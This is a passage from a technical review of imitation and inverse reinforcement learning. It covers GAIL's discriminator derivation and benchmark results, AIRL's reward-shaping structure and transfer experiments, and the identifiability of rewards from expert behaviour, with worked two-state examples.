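where H(d) is the causal entropy of the policy with occupancy measure d. IRL finds the cost c for which min_d L(d, c) is highest, and reinforcement learning finds the d that attains this minimum. L is convex in d and concave in c, and the possible occupancy measures form a closed, bounded and convex set. By the minimax theorem, the value is then the same whichever side chooses first. If the policy goes first, the best reply for the cost makes L equal to −H(d) + ψ*(d − d_E). Because −H is strictly convex in d, only one policy is best against the cost that IRL finds, and both orders lead to it.

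The learner can therefore search for this policy directly, without first finding the cost function. If ψ is constant, ψ* is infinite unless the two occupancy measures are equal, so the learner must match the expert exactly. This is impractical in a large environment, because a few demonstrations contain only a small share of the state-action pairs, and the learner would have to avoid all the others.

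If ψ is instead zero for costs in a class C and infinite for all others, the objective is the common form from the previous section plus an entropy term. This is practical with linear costs, but the learner may fail to imitate an expert if no cost in C explains the expert's behaviour.

### The regulariser that gives a discriminator

Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that allows exact imitation and remains practical in large environments. Theirs excludes any cost that is not negative everywhere. Otherwise, the penalty is the expected discounted sum, over the expert's state-action pairs, of

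g(c) = −c − log(1 − e^c)

This is lowest at c = −0.69 and grows without limit as c approaches zero, so the regulariser heavily penalises costs near zero on the expert's own behaviour. Inserting it into the definition of ψ* gives

ψ*(d_π − d_E) = max_c Σ_{s,a} [ (d_π − d_E)c + d_E(c + log(1 − e^c)) ]

= max_c Σ_{s,a} [ d_π c + d_E log(1 − e^c) ]

= max_D Σ_{s,a} [ d_π log D + d_E log(1 − D) ]

The terms d_E c cancel in the second line. In the third line, D stands for e^c, which lies between 0 and 1 because c is negative. The result is the usual training objective for a classifier that receives state-action pairs from the expert and the learner and estimates the probability D(s, a) that a pair came from the learner. This classifier is the discriminator, and the cost is log D.

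The best value of D for each state–action pair is d_π/(d_π + d_E). With this value, the objective equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures d_π and d_E, apart from constants. The divergence is zero only if the two measures are equal.

### The algorithm

GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, train one network to generate images and another to tell them from real ones. GAIL applies the same idea to behaviour:

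1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator to increase the average of log D over the learner's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the expert's.
3. Take one TRPO step on the policy, using −log D as the reward and, if desired, a bonus of λ times the policy's entropy.
4. Return to step 1.

Suppose the expert in the two-state example goes to B and stays there, while the learner starts by choosing at random. The table shows their discounted visits and the output of an optimal discriminator.

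| State and action | Expert's visits | Learner's visits | D | Reward −log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 2.75 | 1 | 0 |
| A, move | 1 | 2.75 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| B, stay | 9 | 2.25 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| B, move | 0 | 2.25 | 1 | 0 |

The best policy for this reward is to go to B and stay there, as the expert does.

### No reward left at the end

Without an entropy bonus, the learner's best policy copies the expert's exactly. D is then 0.5 for moving in A and for staying in B, so both earn the same reward of 0.69. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, note that an optimal discriminator always ends up at 0.5 for pairs from the expert or the learner. The objective does not determine D for pairs that neither visits.

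The final discriminator is therefore useless as a reward in a new environment. A discriminator saved earlier in training contains more information, but it describes how the expert differed from the learner then, not what the expert wants. Ho and Ermon accepted this limitation because the goal is often just to imitate the expert, and they argued that learning a cost function first takes a lot of computation and does not directly produce a policy. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning later changed the form of the discriminator so that a reward could be recovered.

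### The control experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk. They trained the experts with TRPO on the true cost and gave the learners different numbers of demonstrations, each with about 50 state-action pairs. The baselines were behavioural cloning and the two model-free methods with linear costs: feature matching, which restricts the weights to a ball, and the game-theoretic version, which restricts them to the simplex.

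The table gives scores for the six harder tasks, with the smallest and largest number of demonstrations for each. The scores are rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Feature matching | Game-theoretic | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4 | 82 | – | – | −61 |
| Reacher | 18 | 98 | – | – | 89 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −4 | 21 | 27 | 101 |
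| HalfCheetah | 25 | 84 | 17 | 24 | 108 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1 | 100 | 86 | 101 |
| Hopper | 25 | 95 | 93 | 97 | 100 |
| Walker | 4 | 0 | 54 | 74 | 73 |
| Walker | 25 | 24 | 65 | 70 | 102 |
| Ant | 4 | 39 | −46 | −132 | 76 |
| Ant | 25 | 77 | −118 | −74 | 98 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 13 | 53 | 53 | 107 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 59 | 54 | 53 | 108 |

GAIL clearly did best on the walking and running tasks. On Ant, the linear methods did worse than random behaviour despite having as much interaction with the environment as GAIL. This result supports the argument that a small class of cost functions can prevent imitation. Behavioural cloning did best on Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target. With four demonstrations, a small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score on this task from −61 to 28, still well below that of cloning.

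On the three easiest tasks, GAIL and feature matching usually had similar scores. With a single demonstration of pole balancing, both kept the pole up for the full 200 steps, while cloning averaged 72.

For the walking and running tasks, the averages come from 50 runs of a single trained policy, so they do not show how much results vary between training runs. This variation may be large, since cloning scored 89 on Walker with 11 demonstrations but only 19 with 18.

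Ho and Ermon's choice of data also put cloning at a disadvantage. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) explains that they kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make the task harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it receives the full trajectories. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) found that cloning recovered the expert's performance from ten of Ho and Ermon's demonstrations, but usually failed with very few.

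### Practice in the environment

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. Ho and Ermon used 25 million steps for most of the walking and running tasks and 75 million for the humanoid. This was about as many as the experts had needed to learn from the true cost function, and far too many for most real robots.

Kostrikov and colleagues reduced the number of steps by a factor of about ten. Their method stores all past experience and trains both the policy and the discriminator on it, whereas GAIL discards old data after each update. The discriminator therefore compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's policies so far, much as in the 2004 algorithm. In theory, the method should reweight the stored data to represent the current policy, but it worked well without doing so.

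Ho and Ermon had suggested starting from a cloned policy to reduce the practice needed. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, found that this helps very little in most environments. The cloned policy soon gets worse because its first updates rely on untrained networks.

### A hidden bonus for staying alive

Kostrikov and colleagues also found that GAIL's reward favors longer episodes regardless of the task, because D is less than 1 and −log D is therefore always positive. They replaced the discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.69 per step and contains no information about the expert. On Hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls over, the learner still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioral cloning.

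This bonus may explain part of GAIL's advantage over cloning on Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, where falling also ends the episode. It cannot explain the result on HalfCheetah, where all episodes have the same length.

The same bonus is harmful when the task is to finish quickly. Suppose the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode, while the learner goes back from 2 to 1 once before reaching the goal. An optimal discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for going from 1 to 2, 1.10 for going from 2 to the goal, and 0 for going back. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour, because the learner collects the reward for going from 1 to 2 twice.

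The alternative reward log(1 − D) has the opposite fault. It is always negative, so it encourages the learner to end the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues solved the problem by adding a final state that continues after the episode ends and letting the discriminator learn a reward for it. A simulated robot arm that had failed to learn from 600 human demonstrations then learned quickly.

### Instability and sensitivity to implementation

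Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices. How the program rescaled the observations often mattered more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm, and the same rescaling could help in one environment and hurt in another. Constraints on the discriminator to prevent overfitting mattered mainly on the harder tasks, and with good settings the agents achieved excellent results on the four easiest robot tasks without them.

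The best settings also depended on the source of the demonstrations. GAIL's original reward worked best with human demonstrations, while log(1 − D) − log D, which can be positive or negative, worked best with demonstrations from trained agents. Only two of the environments had human data, so this finding is tentative, but most research in the field tests only on artificial demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues also chose their settings using the true reward, which people who need imitation learning usually do not have.

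Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave each of seven imitation algorithms the same tuning budget and recommended trying non-adversarial methods first. GAIL scored lower than behavioral cloning on Ant (421 to 629), HalfCheetah (−863 to 509) and Hopper (13 to 1,006), and higher only on Walker (281 to 220). The best of the newer methods compared state-action pairs using a fixed similarity measure instead of a trained discriminator.

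Part of GAIL's poor results may come from its setup, which used the reward log(1 − D) − log D without the extra final state. Kostrikov and colleagues had warned that this reward is mostly negative early in training, so agents learn to end episodes quickly. On Hopper, an agent can do that by falling over. But this cannot explain the result on HalfCheetah, where an agent cannot end an episode early.

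A discriminator can fail by being too strong or too weak. *PDM* (2026), a paper on legged robots, reports that discriminators can become overconfident early in training. If D is close to 1 for everything the learner does, the rewards are all close to zero and noise can obscure the differences between them.

*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes a GAIL discriminator that was too weak. Training was stable on a table game with a peg and a ball, but the learner played badly, even though the discriminator's accuracy stayed between 55% and 60%, close to chance, as one would expect if the learner had nearly matched the expert. The discriminator had learned that experts stay close to the ball and apparently little else. The researchers suggest that a discriminator can still help designers find useful terms for a hand-written reward.

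### When cloning does as well

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the usual bound on the reward lost by cloning, which grows with the square of the task's length, is often too high. They study cloning with the log loss and assume that the expert's policy is among the candidates. If the expert is deterministic and the policy uses the same parameters at every step, the lost reward grows only in proportion to the task's length, and it does not grow at all if the total reward is bounded. In their tests on a walking robot and an Atari game, the share of total reward lost did not increase with the task's length.

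They also prove that methods that query the expert during training cannot improve on this in general without further assumptions about the candidate policies. This does not settle the comparison with GAIL, which makes no such queries but is allowed unlimited interaction with the environment.

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain more clearly what practice contributes. The optimal policy depends on the reward and the transition probabilities. A clone has to learn the effects of both from demonstrations, while their adversarial learner uses demonstrations to learn the reward and practice to learn the transitions. When the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which are policies for cloning and rewards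 for their method. Practice therefore reduces the number of demonstrations needed when there are far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies.

Both of these bounds grow as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed loss. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, reduce this to about 1/ε for both demonstrations and practice by penalising large rewards and large departures from a reference policy. Their guarantee is for an objective that includes these penalties, so it is not directly comparable with bounds on lost reward. They add that cloning can succeed without practice in the environment, so imitation does not always require it.

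Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the entropy-regularised form of IRL on which GAIL is based, without GAIL's particular regulariser. They show that cloning with the log loss over a class of policies is equivalent to this form of IRL if the candidate rewards are the logarithms of those policies' action probabilities, multiplied by the weight on entropy. The equivalence holds even for a finite set of demonstrations, so an adversarial learner that can use any reward of this kind has no statistical advantage over cloning.

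## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (2016 to 2018)

GAIL produces a policy, but its final discriminator is useless as a reward. Other researchers wanted a usable reward as well as a policy. They began with maximum-entropy IRL on a real robot and later developed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which is designed to learn a reward that an agent can reuse after its environment or body changes.

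### Guided cost learning

The maximum-entropy model gives each path τ a probability of exp(−c(τ))/Z, where c(τ) is the path's total cost and Z is the sum of exp(−c) over all possible paths. The average negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations is then

L = (average cost of the demonstrations) + log Z

Ziebart and colleagues computed Z exactly, which requires a small set of states and known transition probabilities. A robot arm offers neither. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, instead estimated Z from M paths sampled from a distribution q:

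Z ≈ (1/M) Σ_j exp(−c(τ_j)) / q(τ_j)

Dividing by q corrects for q producing some paths more often than others. Suppose there are only three paths, with costs of 0, 1 and 2, so that Z = 1 + 0.368 + 0.135 = 1.503. If q picks each path a third of the time, the samples contribute 3, 1.10 or 0.41, which average 1.50. If q picks the zero-cost path only 1% of the time, most estimates from a few samples miss that path and come out at about 0.5. But if q picks paths in proportion to exp(−c), every sample gives exactly 1.503.

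The best q is thus the behaviour that the model predicts for the current cost. Finn, Levine and Abbeel approach this q gradually. In each round they run the current controller, update the cost using all the paths collected so far, and improve the controller a little under the new cost. The controller only has to make the estimate of Z accurate, so they never need to solve the full planning problem.

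They also had to include the demonstrations among the sampled paths. Without them, no sampled path resembles a demonstration, so the learner can lower the demonstrations' cost indefinitely without raising its estimate of Z.

The cost function is a neural network that takes the robot's state as input, so nobody has to design features. For a simulated task of inserting a peg into a hole, the network had about 16,000 parameters. Two penalties limit overfitting. One discourages abrupt changes in cost along a path. The other, which suits tasks with a single target, favors a cost that falls steadily along each demonstration.

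In the real-robot tests, people guided the arm of a PR2 through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. One task was to place a plate gently in a slot of a dish rack, and the other was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot located by camera. The table compares success rates with those of relative entropy IRL, an earlier method that does not adapt its sampling distribution. The last column shows results for a new policy trained afterwards on the learned cost alone.

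| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning | New policy from the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simpler cost without hidden layers | 0% | 0% | – |

Finn, Levine and Abbeel had also tried to write a cost function for the plate task by hand, but the resulting movement was so aggressive that it cracked a plate.

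The last column is the best test of the inferred cost, and the result for pouring was poor. Finn, Levine and Abbeel acknowledge that for complex skills the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost. Keeping only the policy is enough for apprenticeship learning, but not when the goal is to infer a reward.

### A discriminator that contains the policy

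Later that year, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that guided cost learning is equivalent to a GAN with a particular discriminator. Let D(τ) be the probability that a path came from the expert (Ho and Ermon's D was the probability that it came from the learner). If p(τ) and q(τ) are the path's probabilities under the expert and the learner, the best possible discriminator is p/(p + q). GAIL's network has to learn this whole ratio. But the learner can calculate the probability of its own actions, so the designer can insert q and leave only the other part to be learned:

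D(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / (exp(f(τ)) + q(τ)), where f(τ) = −c(τ) − log Z

The proof of equivalence treats Z, the cost and the policy in turn. The value of Z that minimises the classifier's loss is the sampling estimate of Z, taken over an equal mix of demonstrations and the learner's paths. With Z at that value, the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the cost parameters is the gradient of the maximum-entropy objective. Finally, the policy minimises the average of

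log(1 − D) − log D = c(τ) + log Z + log q(τ)

which is the expected cost minus the policy's entropy, plus a constant. Guided cost learning trains its controller on the same objective.

When training succeeds, the discriminator's output D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. But D equals 0.5 only if exp(f) = q, so f still gives the log-probability of the expert's behaviour.

The paper by Finn, Christiano and colleagues was purely theoretical. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) ran the first experiments with its method, which they call GAN-GCL, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The method failed on all but the simplest of four control tasks. A discriminator that classifies whole paths overfits easily and gives the policy little useful guidance.

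### From whole paths to single steps

AIRL applies the same idea to one state-action pair at a time:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy, as in GAIL, but the policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D). Substituting the formula for D gives f(s, a) − log π(a|s), so the policy maximises total f plus an entropy bonus, as in maximum causal entropy IRL. To limit forgetting, Fu and colleagues also train the discriminator on the learner's transitions from the previous 20 rounds.

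At the optimum, f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s). For an expert that follows the maximum-causal-entropy policy, this equals Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage of the action. The advantage works as a reward for imitation in the training environment, but it scores each action by how well it served the expert there, so it may be wrong in another environment.

### Potential-based shaping

The advantage is one of many rewards that lead to the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied rewards of the form

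r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function of the state, called the potential. They proved that this change, called potential-based shaping, never alters which policies are optimal. To see why, add up the extra terms along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the leftover term shrinks to zero if Φ is bounded. The return of every path from s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

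In the two-state example, let the reward be 1 for each step in B and 0 for each step in A, and let the potentials be the optimal values, Φ(A) = 9 and Φ(B) = 10.

| State and action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q* | Shaped Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 + 8.1 − 9 = −0.9 | 8.1 | −0.9 |
| A, move | 0 | 0 + 9 − 9 = 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B, stay | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B, move | 1 | 1 + 8.1 − 10 = −0.9 | 9.1 | −0.9 |

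Shaping lowers Q* by 9 for both actions in state A and by 10 for both actions in state B, so the best action in each state does not change. With these potentials, the shaped reward equals the advantage.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the MDP, no other added term is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends their first result to maximum-entropy policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of transformations that leave optimal policies unchanged.

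### When the environment changes

Suppose a learner has stored the shaped rewards above by state and action, and the effects of the two actions in A are then swapped. "Move" now keeps the agent in A but still earns 0, while "stay" leads to B and still earns −0.9. As with the action-based reward in the first section, the agent chooses "move" forever and never reaches B.

The failure comes from storing the reward by action, which fixes Φ(s′) at the state that the action used to reach. A learner that recomputed γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the actual next state would give 0 for going to B and −0.9 for staying in A, and would behave correctly. Fu and colleagues state a theorem that a reward must depend only on the state to work under all possible dynamics. This is too strong, because a state-only reward plus a shaping term computed from the actual next state also works under all dynamics. The counterexample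 in their proof uses a reward attached to actions, and such rewards can fail when the dynamics change.

### Separating the reward from the shaping term

The full version of AIRL gives f a fixed structure:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g depends only on the state, and h is meant to absorb any shaping. After training, the designer keeps g as the reward and discards h. With deterministic transitions and a true reward r(s), the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same structure, so g should match r and h should match V.

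The two-state example shows how this works. If the true reward is again 1 in B and 0 in A, a maximum-causal-entropy expert goes to B with probability 0.71 from either state. At the optimum, f is log 0.71 = −0.34 for any step into B and log 0.29 = −1.24 for any step into A. The four possible steps give four equations:

A to A: g(A) + 0.9h(A) − h(A) = −1.24

A to B: g(A) + 0.9h(B) − h(A) = −0.34

B to A: g(B) + 0.9h(A) − h(B) = −1.24

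B to B: g(B) + 0.9h(B) − h(B) = −0.34

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives h(B) − h(A) = 1. Subtracting the first from the third gives g(B) − g(A) = h(B) − h(A) = 1. This is the true difference in reward between the two states, so only an additive constant remains undetermined. If the actions in A are swapped, an agent that plans with g still goes to B. The method also recovers the scale of the reward, because the model specifies how randomly an expert with a given reward would act.

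### The conditions for recovery

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant under four conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Transitions are deterministic.
- The dynamics are "decomposable", as defined below.
- Training finds the optimal f.

Two states are linked if the agent can reach both of them in one step from some state. The dynamics are decomposable if chains of links connect all the states. Suppose that another state-only reward, r(s) + b(s), explains the expert equally well. Then b(s) = γF(s′) − F(s) for some function F and every possible next state s′ from s. All the possible next states from s must therefore have the same F. If the dynamics are decomposable, F is the same for all states, so b is a constant.

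The *Primer* gives a grid world as an example where this fails. The squares are coloured like a checkerboard and every action moves the agent to a neighbouring square, so the agent alternates between black and white whatever it does. Adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1 from every white one cannot affect its choices, so its behaviour cannot rule out that change. If the agent later gains the option of standing still, it may stop on a black square just because of the added reward. Including a "stay" action in the training environment removes the problem.

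Fu and colleagues say that all their test environments are decomposable. The *Primer* could not determine whether standard benchmarks, such as simulated robots and Atari games, are decomposable.

Random transitions cause a different problem. If both actions in A can lead to B, but with different probabilities, their advantages differ while s and s′ are the same, so no function of the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) can fit both. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f as a noisy estimate of the advantage in such cases, but their recovery proof does not cover them. In the extreme case where either action leads to A or B with equal probability, all the states are linked, but the expert's choices have no effect, so its reward cannot be inferred from them.

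State-only rewards cannot represent an expert that cares about effort, fuel or the price of an action. Rawat and Rust consider both state-only rewards and deterministic dynamics rarely realistic in economics, where the benefit of a choice depends on the choice itself. If rewards depend on actions, the split between g and h is not unique, so the researcher needs a further assumption, such as fixing the reward of one reference action in advance.

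Training is also not guaranteed to reach the optimum. The *Primer* proves that the discriminator's gradient matches the maximum-entropy gradient when f is already an advantage function, but f may not be one during training. The proof also assumes no discounting, although researchers routinely use AIRL with discounting.

### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random MDPs with 16 states, 4 actions and a reward of 1 in one state. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, while a version whose reward could also depend on the action learned a shaped advantage. They then changed the transition probabilities and planned again with each learned reward. The state-only reward gave optimal performance, while the action-dependent reward did only marginally better than acting at random.

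The larger tests used two simulated control tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, where the way round the wall was on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and for the test Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs.

The learners inferred a reward in the original environment and used it to train a new policy in the new environment. GAIL has no reward to reuse, so its policy was run unchanged in the new environment. The last row shows an agent trained on the true reward in the new environment. Fu and colleagues report these scores as averages over five runs, and higher is better.

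| Method | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, original policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL did almost as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The disabled ant learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown, but it scored less than half as much as an ant trained on the true reward. None of the other methods got it to move forward.

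The comparison with GAIL is lopsided because GAIL's policy was not retrained in the new maze or with the new body. The two versions of AIRL make a fairer comparison, since both retrained a policy in the new environment and differed only in whether the reward could depend on actions. That difference accounts for nearly the whole gain. State-only GAN-GCL performed poorly, which shows that restricting the reward to states does not help if the method cannot learn the original task.

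Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the environment stays the same. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one, compared with 1,643 for GAIL and 1,811 for the expert. Across the four benchmark tasks, AIRL with a state-action reward performed about as well as GAIL. A designer has to decide in advance whether the reward will need to transfer to a different environment.

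### Criticism and later methods

Critics disagree about whether decomposability is the right condition. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it overly restrictive and difficult to verify, and attributes failures of transfer to variance in training. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that it can be too weak, because AIRL may fail to recover the reward under some dynamics that satisfy it. The paper proposes requiring instead that the matrix P − I, where P holds the transition probabilities, have rank one less than the number of states. This condition is also insufficient on its own, because the two-state world in which both actions lead to A or B with equal probability meets it, but behaviour there gives no information about the reward.

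Other papers modified the adversarial framework. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lets the reward depend on actions and uses a potential based on empowerment, a measure of how much the agent can influence what happens next. *oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL to policies that choose among "options", which are actions lasting several steps.

*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) adds supervised guidance from the expert's data. It uses the state-action form of AIRL because the state-only form needs the actual next state, which is unavailable in many problems with only recorded data or partial observations. The method therefore applies to more problems, but the recovery theorem depends on the state-only form. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) addresses the instability of adversarial training by replacing the general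 cost network with fuzzy-logic membership functions, which express the degree to which a state belongs to a category such as "fast".

A different response is to collect better demonstrations. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one expert's demonstrations can be enough for the reward to transfer to small changes in the dynamics, and those of two or more experts can be enough for transfer to any dynamics if the experts share a reward and act under sufficiently different dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose the dynamics under which it collects demonstrations, and bounds the number of samples it needs for the reward to transfer.

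## Whether the expert's true reward can be recovered

AIRL's recovery proof assumes that the expert chooses partly at random, and in a known way. This matters because a perfectly optimal expert reveals much less about its reward. If the expert in the two-state example never errs, its choices show only that r_B is at least as large as r_A. A Boltzmann expert makes a mistake less often when the mistake loses more reward, so if β = 1 and the reward depends only on the state, the frequency of its mistakes also shows the size of the gap between r_B and r_A. As in the policy-matching example, going to B 80% of the time from either state implies a gap of 1.54, and going there 90% of the time would imply 2.44.

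An expert's mistakes also let us infer preferences that we could not infer from perfect behaviour. If the expert in the three-state example goes to B 70% of the time, to A 20% and to C 10%, then B is worth 1.39 more than A, and A is worth 0.77 more than C.

If β is unknown, the sizes of the gaps again cannot be recovered, because the behaviour determines only β times each gap. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, makes the same point about rescaled rewards and the scale of the noise. The ratio of the gaps can still be recovered, since the gap between B and A is 1.8 times the gap between A and C for any β.

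Estimating how strongly a very good expert prefers one action to another also takes many recorded choices. If the expert errs once in a thousand choices on average, there is a 37% chance that a thousand recorded choices contain no errors, and the best-fitting gap is then infinite.

### Which rewards fit a given policy

These calculations relied on a reward that depends only on the state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what remains without that restriction. Their expert maximises its total reward plus λ times the entropy of its policy, as in maximum causal entropy IRL, so λ plays the role of 1/β. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward makes π optimal with v as its value function:

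r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a)v(s′)

To see why, recall that this expert picks an action with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ), so Q = V + λ log π. Q is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for r gives the formula with v = V. Conversely, the formula gives Q = v + λ log π for any v. The action probabilities sum to 1, so λ log Σ_a exp(Q/λ) = v, which is the soft Bellman equation.

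The policy therefore leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to Cao and colleagues and to earlier work in econometrics by Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend it to continuous states and actions, where the reward can also vary freely on behaviour that has probability zero under the expert's policy.

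The table shows three of the rewards that fit an expert who goes to B 80% of the time from either state, with λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and v(A) = 0. For each reward, the last column gives the probability that an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 goes to B.

| What the agent values | v(B) | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Goes to B at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain actions | 0 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 80% |
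| Being in B | 1.54 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.07 | −0.07 | 68% |
| The trip from A to B | −1.54 | −1.61 | 1.16 | −0.38 | −3.15 | 88% |

At γ = 0.9 the three agents behave identically, although the one that values the trip is worse off in B than in A. At γ = 0.5 they behave differently, because the future counts for less. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that observing two policies for the same reward, under different discount factors or transition probabilities, determines the reward up to a constant if the two problems differ enough.

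The proof compares two rewards that each fit both policies. By the formula, their difference must have the form w(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a)w(s′) in the first problem. It must have the same form in the second, with w̃ in place of w and the second problem's discount factor and transition probabilities. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for each state and action, with two unknowns per state. Constant functions always solve the equations. If w or w̃ is constant in every solution, the two rewards can differ only by a constant. In the two-state example, either changing the discount factor or swapping the actions in A is enough to ensure this.

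In practice, the two problems must also differ enough for an observer to tell the agents apart. At γ = 0.89, the agent that values being in B goes there 79.75% of the time, and the agent that values certain actions still goes there 80% of the time. An observer would need about 26,000 choices just to reduce the standard error to the size of that difference. Cao and colleagues warn that the stability of the recovered reward depends on how much the equations magnify such errors (their conditioning).

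If the task has a deadline, a second environment may not be needed. Only the immediate reward matters on the last step, so the three agents act differently in state A. The agent that values certain actions goes to B 80% of the time, the one that values being in B goes there 50% of the time, and the one that values the trip goes there 94% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward that stays the same over time can be identified up to a constant if the observer knows the deadline and any final reward, every state is reachable, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits to states.

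For rewards that depend only on the state, they also give an exact condition that covers random transitions. The expert's policy determines the reward up to a constant if and only if no non-constant function of the state has the same expected next value under every action. The world in which both actions lead to A or B with equal probability fails this condition, although it satisfies AIRL's decomposability condition. An observer can also partly test whether the reward depends only on the state. In the two-state example, no state-only reward fits an expert that goes to B 80% of the time from A and 60% from B.

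Economists often remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in advance, which gives a unique answer but not necessarily the right one. If the observer sets the reward for "stay" to zero in both states, the expert who goes to B 80% of the time appears to gain 13.9 from moving to B and to lose 13.9 from moving back. If the expert actually values being in B, this reward reproduces its behaviour, but the observer would be wrong about why it moves there.

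### Which ambiguities do harm

A learner often does not need a unique reward, because every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, therefore compare what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward with what can stay undetermined without affecting each later use. Their rewards can depend on the state, the action and the next state.

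The reward is most ambiguous when the expert is optimal. The observer can choose any value function, and then any rewards that make the expert's actions best under it. Skalse and colleagues assume that the expert takes every optimal action with some positive probability. Under that assumption, an expert that always goes to B shows that B is strictly better, which rules out the zero reward. Without the assumption, the zero reward is again consistent with the expert's behavior, which is the degeneracy Ng and Russell described.

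If a Boltzmann or maximum-causal-entropy expert has a known β, its choices determine the reward except for potential-based shaping and how an action's reward is divided among its possible next states. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, and the expert's choices show that its average reward is 5. The rewards for reaching X and Y could then be 5 and 5, 0 and 10, or 1,000 and −990.

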